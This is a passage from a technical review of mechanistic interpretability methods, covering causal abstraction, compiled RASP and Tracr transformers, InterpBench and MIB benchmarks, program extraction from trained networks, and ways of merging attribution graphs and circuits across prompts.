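They assume that components affect each other only through a small number of hidden factors. If ten neurons each affect ten later neurons, a full graph needs 100 edges. With one factor between them, it needs only 20. In general, neuron *i* affects neuron *j* exactly when some factor *k* connects them:

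*A*ᵢⱼ = 1 if *Q*ᵢₖ = 1 and *R*ⱼₖ = 1 for at least one *k*

The table *A* records which neurons affect which, *Q* records which neurons feed each factor, and *R* records which neurons each factor drives. A neuron can take part in several factors, whereas constructive abstraction requires each high-level variable to have its own separate set of neurons.

The paper proves that if a system has this form, its factors are a valid causal abstraction of it. It also assumes that each factor has anchors, meaning at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one driven only by that factor. Without anchors, someone could split a factor in two without changing any observable effect. With them, the factors' connections are unique except for the order in which the factors are listed. If each factor is also a weighted sum of its inputs, its values are unique except for their scale and offset.

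On artificial systems that met the assumptions, the method recovered the factors with an average correlation of 0.83 across 13 settings in which at least one direction of influence was linear. But in the settings with published controls, random mixtures of the correct factors still scored 0.64 to 0.70. The method scored well above this range in one setting with 64 variables, at 0.93, but in another with 16 variables it scored only 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the control.

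Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks to recognise numbers divisible by 6 and looked for three factors among their 96 hidden neurons. A natural way to do this task is to check divisibility by 2 and by 3. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships, the match was 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and only 0.32 for divisibility by 3. Irrelevant properties, such as divisibility by 7, scored at most 0.14.

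The method therefore found something related to the task. But checking divisibility by 2 needs only the last digit, and the evidence for the harder step is weak, so the networks may have used another strategy. The researchers didn't test whether changing a factor changes a network's answer, so they haven't shown that the factors are correct summaries of these networks. They also had to choose the number of factors in advance, and their guarantees assume that this number is right.

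### Testing a supernode or a class of heads

A "Texas" supernode represents only one value of the variable "state" and is therefore not yet a variable in this sense. The variable must also be able to take other values, such as California, so the group that represents it would have to include the features for every state in the test, with a map from their joint activity to one state. Researchers usually build a supernode from a single prompt, which leaves the other values undefined.

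The definition also doesn't cover the usual interventions. Multiplying the Texas features by −1 gives the group activations that probably never occur on a real prompt, and no value of the variable "state" corresponds to minus Texas. The simple model then makes no prediction, so the intervention's success or failure is only weak evidence about whether the variable is correct. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by using activations that the group has on another prompt.

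For the Dallas prompt, a proper set of tests might look like this:

| Requirement | Test of the "state" group | Use in supernode studies |
|---|---|---|
| A new value changes the answer | Insert its activations from a prompt about Oakland and expect "Sacramento" | Some similar swaps, often with amplified features |
| The same value keeps the answer | Insert its activations from a prompt about Houston and expect "Austin" | Usually omitted |
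| The group carries the state and not the city | Insert its Houston activations into a question about Dallas's mayor and expect no change | Usually omitted |
| Every member belongs | Leave out one member at a time and repeat the swaps | Usually omitted |

The third test matters because of the BERT result. A group that stored only the city could pass the first two tests, since later layers could still work out the capital from the city. The swaps test the whole variable only if they also cover many pairs of states in both directions and attention patterns can change in response.

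Birardi and Paulo's swaps between capitals come closest to measuring interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Their success rates are not IIA scores, however, because Birardi and Paulo amplified the new features and counted a swap as successful if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next few words. Repeating the swaps without amplification would show how much of the success depended on it.

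Ordinary constructive abstraction only requires interventions on the simple model and the network to give matching results, so even perfect agreement wouldn't confirm every arrow in a diagram. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter form in which each rule of the simple model must match its own piece of the network. The paper doesn't establish how often typical abstractions meet this standard.

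Classes of attention heads don't always match variables one to one. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit carry two variables, the repeated name and its position. Wang and colleagues tested both with a method close to an interchange intervention, but they reported average logit differences, so we still don't know how often individual swaps produce the predicted name.

The variable for where the repeated name first appears may have to cover all seven duplicate-token and induction heads, because both classes pass this information on. The name movers would probably pass a swap test easily, but they carry the answer itself, much like the total in the addition task. Backup heads are the hardest to fit into a causal model of the task, because nobody has proposed a variable that they represent when the network is intact.

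## Can transformers compiled from known programs test a grouping?

When a proposed variable fails a swap test, the variable may be wrong, or the researcher may have looked for it in the wrong components. These two explanations are hard to tell apart in a language model because nobody knows the algorithm it uses. A compiled transformer avoids this problem because its weights come from a program that a person wrote, so researchers know what each part does.

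### From a written program to weights

The usual language for such programs is RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A RASP variable has one value for each position in the input. The language has two main kinds of operation. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from that position's existing values, as an MLP layer does. For each position, a select-aggregate operation chooses which positions to read from and averages a variable over them, as an attention head does.

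*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler of the same name that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler represents the program as a graph of variables and works out which values each variable can take. It then converts every elementwise operation into a small MLP and every select-aggregate operation into an attention head, and arranges them in layers so that each variable is computed before it is used. Each variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream.

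Their main example, which Miller and colleagues also used in their work on ablation, calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", counting the current one. The first step sets a variable called is_x to 1 wherever the token is "x" and to 0 elsewhere. The second averages is_x over the current position and all earlier ones. On the input "x a c x", the variables take these values:

| Variable | x | a | c | x | Component that computes it |
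|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | First MLP layer |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Second attention layer |

At "c", for example, the average is (1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1/3.

The network also has a first attention layer and a second MLP layer, which do nothing and are there only because the architecture has to alternate between the two types. Of the 14 dimensions in the residual stream, 12 hold information about the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs.

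### A correct grouping to compare with

The program gives a grouping of the network's parts, because parts that compute the same variable belong together. In the fraction program, each variable has only one component, so there is nothing to merge. Lindner and colleagues' sorting program is more useful. For each number in a list, it counts the smaller numbers to find where that number should go, then moves it there. To count, an attention head computes 1/(1 + *w*), where *w* is the count, and the MLP after it converts this into *w*. The head and the MLP therefore form one group, and the head that moves the numbers forms another.

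Even here, the grouping is correct only at a chosen level of detail. It would also be correct to treat 1/(1 + *w*) as a separate variable and put the head and the MLP in different groups. A fair test would have to fix the level of detail in advance or accept both groupings.

Neurons form larger groups than heads do. The compiler combines MLPs that can run in parallel into one layer, so a layer can contain neurons for several variables. The program determines which neurons belong to which variable.

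To score a proposed grouping, researchers can use the adjusted Rand index. It looks at every pair of items and counts an agreement if both groupings put the pair together or both keep it apart. It then corrects for the agreements expected by chance. In the form given in *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024), it is

adjusted Rand index = (agreements − expected agreements) ÷ (pairs − expected agreements)

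Suppose the true groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the proposed groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Four pairs are together in both groupings (1–2, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6) and six are apart in both, so the groupings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs.

The expected number of agreements is the average over random shuffles of the items that keep the group sizes fixed. The true grouping puts 6 of the 15 pairs together and the proposed one puts 7 together, so on average a shuffle would leave 6 × 7 ÷ 15 = 2.8 pairs together in both groupings and 9 × 8 ÷ 15 = 4.8 pairs apart in both, for a total of 7.6. The index is (10 − 7.6) ÷ (15 − 7.6), or about 0.32. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones average 0.

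The proposal's plain rate of agreement, 10 out of 15 pairs, is much higher than its index score, but random groups of these sizes would agree on about half the pairs. A single misplaced item can lower the index this much when groups are small. The index also ignores the edges between groups, and it penalises a misplaced neuron equally whether or not the neuron matters to the output. If every true group has only one member, all mergers score 0, even sensible ones.

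Interpretability researchers already use the index for other purposes. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) clusters tasks by how many important neurons they share and compares the clusters with four cognitive domains. This comparison measures agreement with human categories rather than with a known algorithm.

### Finding the right components

Most tests on known circuits have checked whether a method can find the circuit's components and connections, which must happen before they can be grouped. One such method, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), tries removing connections and leaves out those whose loss barely changes the output. In early tests that included compiled models, ACDC did about as well as subnetwork probing, which trains a mask to switch off as much of the network as possible without harming performance. All three methods scored perfectly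 on Miller and colleagues' corrected test on the fraction program, so it was too easy to show which method is best.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made harder test cases by training new networks to carry out the compiled programs. They assigned each step of a program to an attention head or MLP in the new network. They then used interchange intervention training, in which they replaced a component's output with its value on another input, made the same swap at the matching step of the compiled program, and penalised any difference between the final outputs.

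Ordinary interchange intervention training never swaps the states of components that have no assigned step, so these can learn to do part of the computation while the assigned components still pass every test. Gupta and colleagues introduced strict interchange intervention training, which also swaps the states of the unassigned components and penalises the network if this makes its answer wrong. It also penalises wrong answers when nothing has been swapped.

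InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, 85 from compiled programs and one that uses a simplified version of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until every swap on the validation data gave the expected result. Unassigned components often affected the output without the strict penalty, but had little effect with it, whether the researchers replaced their states with states from other inputs or with averages. Setting them to zero did change the output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

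They then ran five discovery methods on the 16 models and measured how well each separated connections in the circuit from connections outside it. ACDC clearly beat the version of subnetwork probing that masks whole components (*p* ≈ 0.0004), a difference that the earlier tests had not detected. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping a connection, and integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging over several steps. Edge attribution patching without this averaging did poorly, possibly because training the networks to perfect scores had left them with very small gradients.

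In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared scores on a known circuit with scores on ordinary language models. They trained a network to implement a known IOI circuit and calculated the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. For ordinary models, they measured how far a circuit's performance was from the full model's, averaged over circuits of many sizes.

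| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small on IOI: distance from full model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

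Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 and the worst on the known circuit, where it tended to rank the correct connections below the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They gave this slow method fewer examples, and measuring connections one at a time can miss what happens when several change together. The two scores are a good reason not to treat a faithful circuit as a correct one, though they don't prove that the GPT-2 circuit is wrong, because they come from different networks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a follow-up competition, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

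Choosing the more faithful of two circuits can also mean choosing the wrong one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took ten InterpBench models and made many circuits of the same size by replacing parts of each known circuit with other connections. For each pair of altered circuits, they checked whether the one with the more faithful output probabilities also gave the model's answer more often on new prompts.

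When the missing parts were filled in with activations from other prompts, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. With zeros, the range was 8.4% to 70.2%. Some altered circuits scored higher than the known one while reproducing much less of the model's behaviour. The results with activations from other prompts are fairly reassuring, because most of the mistakes were rare or reduced accuracy only slightly. But software that merged parts whenever a faithfulness score stayed high would make the same errors, especially if it set the remaining parts to zero.

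### Naming roles and recognising algorithms

Two studies from 2026 go beyond finding components. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) traced each of the 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits back to its program variable. They asked language-model agents to work out what each component does. An agent could inspect a component, propose a role and test it with interventions. It then had to choose one of five labels, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a property or "aggregator" for one that combines information across positions.

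The best agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right label for 79% of components. Calling every component a "mapper", the most common label, would have scored 44%. The written descriptions were weaker, with a best average score of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what agents can now do.

The five labels resemble functional classes of attention heads, but assigning them doesn't determine which parts to merge. The fraction program has one indicator and one aggregator. A larger program could have two indicators that detect different things, and an agent could label both correctly without knowing that they belong to separate variables.

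In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tested whether researchers can tell that two networks use the same algorithm without working out what that algorithm is. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. They used Gupta and colleagues' technique to train 100 networks for each program.

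Their measure compares a network's internal states with those of a variant of itself and those of a network from another set. The score is near 0 if the variant is consistently more similar, and near 1 if similarity can't distinguish the variant from the other network. Networks trained on the same program scored high. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other but 0.01 with the counting programs. These networks are useful for testing groupings because all 600 do the same task with at least 96% accuracy but shouldn't all have the same groups. If a method found a "sorted list" group in a network that counts, the group would reflect the task rather than the network.

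### The missing test of merging

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether grouping software can recover the groups of a known program. One obstacle may be that the available circuits are small. Those in Khan and colleagues' benchmark average 1.94 heads and MLPs, so many have nothing to merge at that level.

The second half of MIB comes fairly close to testing a grouping. Mueller and colleagues tested how well methods find the dimensions or features that jointly hold a given variable, such as the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Distributed alignment search did best overall, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's state. But for the carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the variable gave the expected answer only 65% of the time, even at the best layer. Llama learned its own way of adding, so we can't tell whether the search failed or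 Llama doesn't carry in this way. A network with a known program would remove that ambiguity.

A direct test of merging could work as follows:

1. Choose programs with several variables, and build networks in which several parts compute each one. The IOI model in InterpBench is already close, because each step of its circuit has a whole layer with four heads.
2. Give every grouping method the correct parts but no information about the program, so that mistakes in finding parts don't affect the result.
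3. Compare each method's groups with the true ones using the adjusted Rand index, and do the same for random groups of equal size.
4. Reduce each proposed group to one variable and measure how often it predicts the network's output after a swap.
5. Repeat the test with parts chosen by an automatic discovery method, to see how errors in finding and merging add up.

Strict training only requires a network's assigned parts to carry a variable together, so one or two heads in a layer of four might do nothing. Researchers would have to identify any such heads by swapping heads separately and in combination before treating the layer as the true group.

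Step 4 matters because a grouping that differs from the program's could still predict every swap. Its low index would then reflect another valid description rather than a mistake. The test could also show how the criteria differ. Methods that group strongly connected parts would probably merge is_x with frac_prevs, since one feeds the other. ADAG compares causes and effects instead, and would be a natural method to try first.

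### Are compiled networks too tidy?

A grouping method that works on compiled networks may not work on language models. Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and its variables don't share dimensions, so there is no superposition. The method might succeed only because parts that don't interact have zeros between them.

RASP is also a restrictive language. A RASP selector gives equal weight to all the positions it chooses and none to the rest, which ordinary attention can only approximate. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) lists this among RASP's unrealistic assumptions. RASP also can't express a small increase in one word's probability, although many components of real circuits work by making such increases. Lindner and colleagues therefore call success on compiled models a minimum bar for a method, not a full validation.

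People may also write programs that differ from the ones networks learn. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that RASP's creators compared the attention patterns their programs predicted with those of trained transformers. The similarity varied, and the patterns for reversing a string matched only partly.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks less tidy by compressing them. They froze the layers and trained a single matrix to project the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while keeping both the final output and each layer's output close to the original. The fraction program worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. The compressed network mostly kept separate dimensions for the important variables, dropped the dimensions for tokens other than "x", and stored less important information in superposition.

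Compression can also change how a network computes its answer. The compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number. The same components may still compute the target position, so the grouping could still be correct, but researchers would have to check this before using the grouping as ground truth.

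InterpBench is a more thorough reply because its networks learn their weights. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plot, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network. When they removed the components that ACDC rejected, the changes in accuracy were also closer to those in ordinary networks than the changes in compiled networks were. But each network is tiny and performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders because their models have too few features for a meaningful test, so InterpBench can't yet test supernodes made from sparse autoencoder features.

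They also argue that a method that fails on these small networks will fail on large language models. This is plausible but not certain, because the unusual training could cause some failures, as the small gradients suggest. Methods that succeed on the small networks don't reliably succeed on large models either. In Khan and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best descriptions of components in known circuits. On a ten-component arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, human judges rated one of its descriptions correct, compared with eight for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but the reversal is large.

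### Extracting programs from trained transformers

Researchers can also try to recover a program from an ordinary trained network. Earlier projects used easier cases. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) set out to train a model that translates compiled weights back into RASP. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes other projects that trained transformers under constraints that allow them to be converted into programs.

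In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked with small GPT-2-style networks trained in the standard way. They first rewrote the whole network as a program in a version of RASP with ordinary attention. Each path through the network became a separate variable, so the program grew exponentially with the number of layers. They then pruned every part that had little causal effect and, where possible, replaced learned operations with simple ones such as "select the matching token". They counted a program as a success if it gave the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

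The first translation of a one-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string had 56 lines, and the first translation of a four-layer network for the same task had 16,201,616. Pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs that count how often each character appears and use the counts as output scores.

These programs also merge parts that a circuit graph would keep separate. When a network copies a string, the next token could come from any earlier position, so a circuit graph would need a connection from each position. The extracted program represents all these connections with a single operation that acts like an induction head and works for strings of different lengths.

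Huang and colleagues recovered programs for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages on which networks could handle longer inputs than they were trained on. They recovered none from networks that couldn't do this, which they take as a sign that those networks contain no short program. But at least one failure seems to come from the method. They recovered similar programs from networks that track nested brackets up to depths of 2, 4 and 12, but none from the depth-3 network, because they couldn't simplify its normalisation step.

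A network from which a program has been extracted could be a more realistic test of grouping, although the "correct" groups would then depend on the extraction. It is unclear whether this approach can work on language models. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole model would reduce to a simple program, but think parts of it might.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried a looser version on individual attention heads. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of where each head attends and asked it to write Python code that predicts the pattern from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, including GPT-2 small and Llama-3B, then chose the best program for each head from all those written. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one written for a different head.

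Heads that share a program form a kind of automatic functional class. Hayes and colleagues tested broader classes by having a language model sort the programs into six categories. Replacing a quarter of the heads with their best programs raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. When they used programs from the wrong categories, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

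The large gap shows that the programs capture something important about where heads attend. But many of the best-fitting heads attend mostly to the first token, and in TinyLlama, removing the first quarter of heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs. The programs also don't describe what a head does with the information it copies, so a name mover and a negative name mover could share a program because both attend to names, even though their effects are opposite.

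## Can graphs from many prompts be merged into one general circuit?

A program extracted from a network describes what the network does on a whole class of inputs, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind listed this restriction to single prompts among the method's most notable limitations. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs execution traces, meaning records of the steps a model takes on one input. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. It can also show how the model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, but not how it stores facts in general.

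Researchers usually find a general algorithm by studying many related prompts and working out what they have in common. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggested automating this by merging the graphs of several prompts.

### Why the graphs don't line up

Overlaying the graphs and averaging their edges, the obvious way to merge them, works only if each node has the same function in every graph, and often it doesn't.

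In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire studied the greater-than task by training a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and building a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The researchers picked the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely outputs, then measured them on about 100 prompts with different start years. One feature affected the output only for start years from 1706 to 1714, where it promoted endings between about 10 and 30. It would have no effect in a graph for 1750, where other features presumably serve the same function. Merging the two graphs node by node would produce two sets of narrow features, and the result would not show that both belong to a single comparison.

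The problem comes partly from the features. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had earlier used many prompts to study the same model, and the effects of the neurons they highlighted adjusted to the start year across the whole range.

Token positions don't line up across prompts either. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second "John" is the tenth token if every word and comma counts as one. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the second "Daniel" is the eleventh. Matching positions by number would therefore merge the second "John" with the other prompt's comma.

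Even if the nodes and positions match, averaging can combine mechanisms that never operate together. Suppose a model uses the path A → B → answer on half the prompts and C → D → answer on the rest. The average graph contains both paths at half strength, as if the model used both at once. An edge of +1 on some prompts and −1 on equally many others averages to zero. A merged graph can also contain a path that none of the original graphs has. If one graph has an edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another has an edge from "Texas" to "say Houston", the merged graph has a path from "Dallas" to "say Houston".

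### Reading general connections from the weights

Researchers can avoid merging graphs by reading connections from the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. Part of each edge in an attribution graph goes straight through the residual stream, and attention heads carry the rest between positions. The direct part is the source feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number, the virtual weight:

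*V*ᵢⱼ = (sum of the vectors that feature *i* writes before feature *j*'s layer) · (vector that feature *j* reads with)

The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so nearly every pair has a nonzero virtual weight, even pairs that are never active on the same text. The team that developed attribution graphs found that many of the largest virtual weights for a feature that promotes saying the name of a game linked it to features with no clear relation to games.

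One remedy is to take account of how often the two features are active together. The team's measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

TWERAᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢⱼ × E[*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ] ÷ E[*a*ⱼ]

Here *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the activations of the source and the target, and E is an average over a large body of text. The ratio is the source's average activation, weighted more heavily where the target is strongly active.

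Suppose the target is active on 1% of tokens, always with an activation of 1. Source A has a virtual weight of 0.4 and an activation of 3 on half of those tokens, so the ratio is 0.015 ÷ 0.01 = 1.5 and its TWERA is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. Source B has a virtual weight of 2, five times that of source A, but its TWERA is 0 because it is never active at the same time as the target.

For the game feature, TWERA removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee. But TWERA depends heavily on which features are active together. Some connections with tiny virtual weights received high scores, so the correction does more than remove interference.

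TWERA also barely captures inhibition. If one feature always keeps another switched off, the two are never active together, so their TWERA is 0 however strong the negative weight. This can hide the most important step in a circuit. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for declining to answer, which helps explain why the model answers. It also leaves out everything that attention carries between positions. In the Dallas prompt, this includes whatever moves information from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence.

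The clearest success came from studying a narrow task instead. The team took the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku that were active on at least 10 of its 10,000 addition prompts and looked at the plain virtual weights between them. Most of the connections made sense, and they extended the structure of the 36 + 59 graph to sums that no single graph could cover. For example, features for sums ending in 5 get input from the lookup features for 6 and 9 and from those for 7 and 8.

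Addition is an unusually favourable case because all the prompts have the same layout. Elsewhere, the team found most global connections hard to understand. One exception was the input to the general features for harmful requests, which comes from features for many specific kinds of harm. Virtual weights describe the transcoder, so readable connections don't prove that the model computes its answers in the same way.

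### Voting on edges

Another approach is to make several graphs and count how many contain each edge. A union keeps edges that appear in at least one graph, an intersection keeps only those that appear in all of them, and a vote sets a threshold in between.

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, applied this idea, known as bagging, to graphs for Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The graphs in each vote came from a single prompt with different pruning thresholds, so the method tests whether an edge depends on the researcher's settings and not whether it holds across prompts. Parekh measured the influence retained, which is the total influence on the output through the chosen edges divided by the total in the unpruned graph. With 25 combinations of thresholds, the results were:

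| Share of graphs that must contain an edge | Edges kept | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,178 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1,588 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 180 | 0.72 |

The strictest vote used about one forty-fifth as many edges as the loosest and retained four-fifths as much influence.

Parekh's main comparison used only three settings and is less informative about voting. The consensus had 625 edges and retained 0.78 of the influence, compared with 25,478 edges and 0.93 for the union. But the smallest of the three graphs also had 625 edges and retained 0.78. The reported overlaps exactly match what we would see if each larger graph contained the smaller ones. In that case, the intersection is the most heavily pruned graph, and no vote is needed to find it. The vote over 25 settings did more, since it kept fewer edges than that graph.

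Parekh also tested whether the consensus picks out positions that affect the model's answer. He set half of the model's activations to zero, restored some of the zeroed activations at consensus positions, and measured how far the right answer's logit recovered. The average recovery was 19.4, compared with 1.6 for matched positions outside the consensus, and the consensus positions did better on 17 of 20 prompts. When he used activations from another prompt instead of zeros, the consensus positions did better on only 13 of 20, which could easily be chance.

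Voting across prompts would be harder. Claude completes twelve prompts with "during", but the intersection of their graphs would contain no "say during" feature, because no single one was active on all twelve. Edges between narrow features would look unstable even if the concepts behind them were always connected. Software would have to group the features before counting votes. An edge from a "state" group to a "say a capital" group could then get votes from prompts about both Texas and California. ADAG's clusters would not always help, because ADAG separates neurons that never appear on the same prompt.

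### Matching positions by role

Most automatic circuit searches ignore token positions. They keep or remove a connection at every position at once, which makes circuits from different prompts easy to compare. But two circuits can then look the same even if they use a connection at different positions.

Position-aware circuit discovery, introduced in 2025, decides separately for each token position what belongs in the circuit. When prompts differ in length, matching positions by role, such as "repeated name" or "last word", instead of by number helps. The second "John" in one prompt would then line up with the second "Daniel" in another, even though one is the tenth token and the other the eleventh.

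Researchers still have to choose the roles, and their choice can affect the result. In indirect object identification (IOI), they could label the two opening names by order, as first and second, or by function, as the repeated name and the answer. If the sentence begins "John and Mary" instead of "Mary and John", the function labels swap positions but the order labels don't. The same set of prompts might therefore seem to share one mechanism under one labeling and need two under the other.

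### Counting small patterns

A more tentative method counts small wiring patterns, called motifs, and compares the counts with those in randomly rewired graphs. It doesn't match nodes or positions. One common motif is the feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B. In the Dallas graph, for example, "Dallas" features affect "say Austin" features both directly and through "Texas" features.

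In an informal analysis of 99 public attribution graphs, all had more feedforward loops than their rewired versions, whether the prompt involved arithmetic, code or a harmful request. But the count may partly measure how often the transcoder duplicates a feature across layers. For example, if it splits "Texas" into two features in successive layers, with the first feeding the second and both feeding "say Austin", those three features form a feedforward loop. Motif counts also ignore what the features represent, so they could help researchers spot unusual graphs but can't produce a general circuit for a task.

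### Does one task have one circuit?

All of these methods assume that the prompts share a mechanism worth merging. Franco and colleagues examined this assumption by tracing a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. Their method, ACC++, looks for the causes of each attention head's choice of where to attend. Let *x* be the model's state at the current position and *y* its state at an earlier one. The head's score for attending from one to the other is

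score = *x*ᵀΩ*y* = *σ*₁(*x* · *u*₁)(*v*₁ · *y*) + *σ*₂(*x* · *u*₂)(*v*₂ · *y*) + …

The matrix Ω comes from the head's weights. Each term on the right pairs a direction *u* at the current position with a direction *v* at the earlier position, and *σ* sets the term's strength. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. The software ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight and removes them one by one until that weight falls below a threshold. It treats the removed signals as the causes, then repeats the process for the attention heads that wrote them. This takes only one run of the model and needs no transcoder or comparison prompt.

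Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced those that the model answered correctly. They measured how different two circuits are with the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit)

If two circuits have 150 connections each and share 100, they have 200 distinct connections in total, so the distance between them is 0.5. The researchers then repeatedly merged the closest clusters of circuits.

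The clusters differed between models. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into one cluster for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller clusters that matched the wording, and name order made little difference. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits tended only slightly to separate by name order, and several clusters contained both name orders and different wordings.

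Franco and colleagues compared the circuits at three increasingly fine levels of detail, by their components, by their connections, and by their connections and signal directions together. The clusters generally became clearer at each finer level. The paper shows the separation in plots of the distances but doesn't give a score for it, so it is hard to say how much cleaner the split is in GPT-2 than in Gemma.

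To summarise each cluster, they chose the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in that cluster. The representative is therefore always a circuit traced on a real prompt, which avoids the main danger of averaging.

The representatives for GPT-2 suggest why name order matters. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as the second item in a pair. Name mover 9.9 uses this signal to find the answer. When the answer is the first name, the same signal would point to the wrong person, and 9.9 relies instead on broader signals about parallel or repeated structure. A graph averaged over both orders would show 9.9 using both sets of signals at once. The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the difference between them, because only 63% of the signals tested in GPT-2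 had a description that fit their strongest examples reliably better than random ones.

Separate clusters don't always mean separate mechanisms. In Pythia, the circuit for a prompt where two people were "commuting to" a place is very similar to the circuit for one where they were "working at" it, but has an extra step for the additional "to". In GPT-2, head 3.2 in one representative receives nearly the same signal as head 4.7 in the other, but the Jaccard distance counts them as different parts.

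Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one cluster could do the task on prompts from another. Without such a test, a large distance could reflect two strategies or two ways of carrying out the same strategy.

### Different connections, same behaviour

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this kind of transfer test in their study of copying. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They made prompts from words in four frequency ranges, from rare to common, plus a control set that mixed the ranges in natural proportions. The task and prompt layout were the same in every set.

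They ran three circuit searches for each of the five sets in five Pythia models, sampling new prompts for each search. In the table, overlap is 1 minus the Jaccard distance. The last column gives the share of a full circuit's accuracy that remains after keeping only the connections found for all five sets.

| Model | Overlap, same set | Overlap, different sets | Accuracy on own set | Accuracy on other sets | Accuracy kept by intersection |
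|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% | 53% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% | 14% |

In the largest model, two circuits for the same set of words overlapped by only 0.39, barely more than two circuits for different sets. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from the search and the sample of prompts, not word frequency. Yet the circuits did almost as well on other sets of words as on their own.

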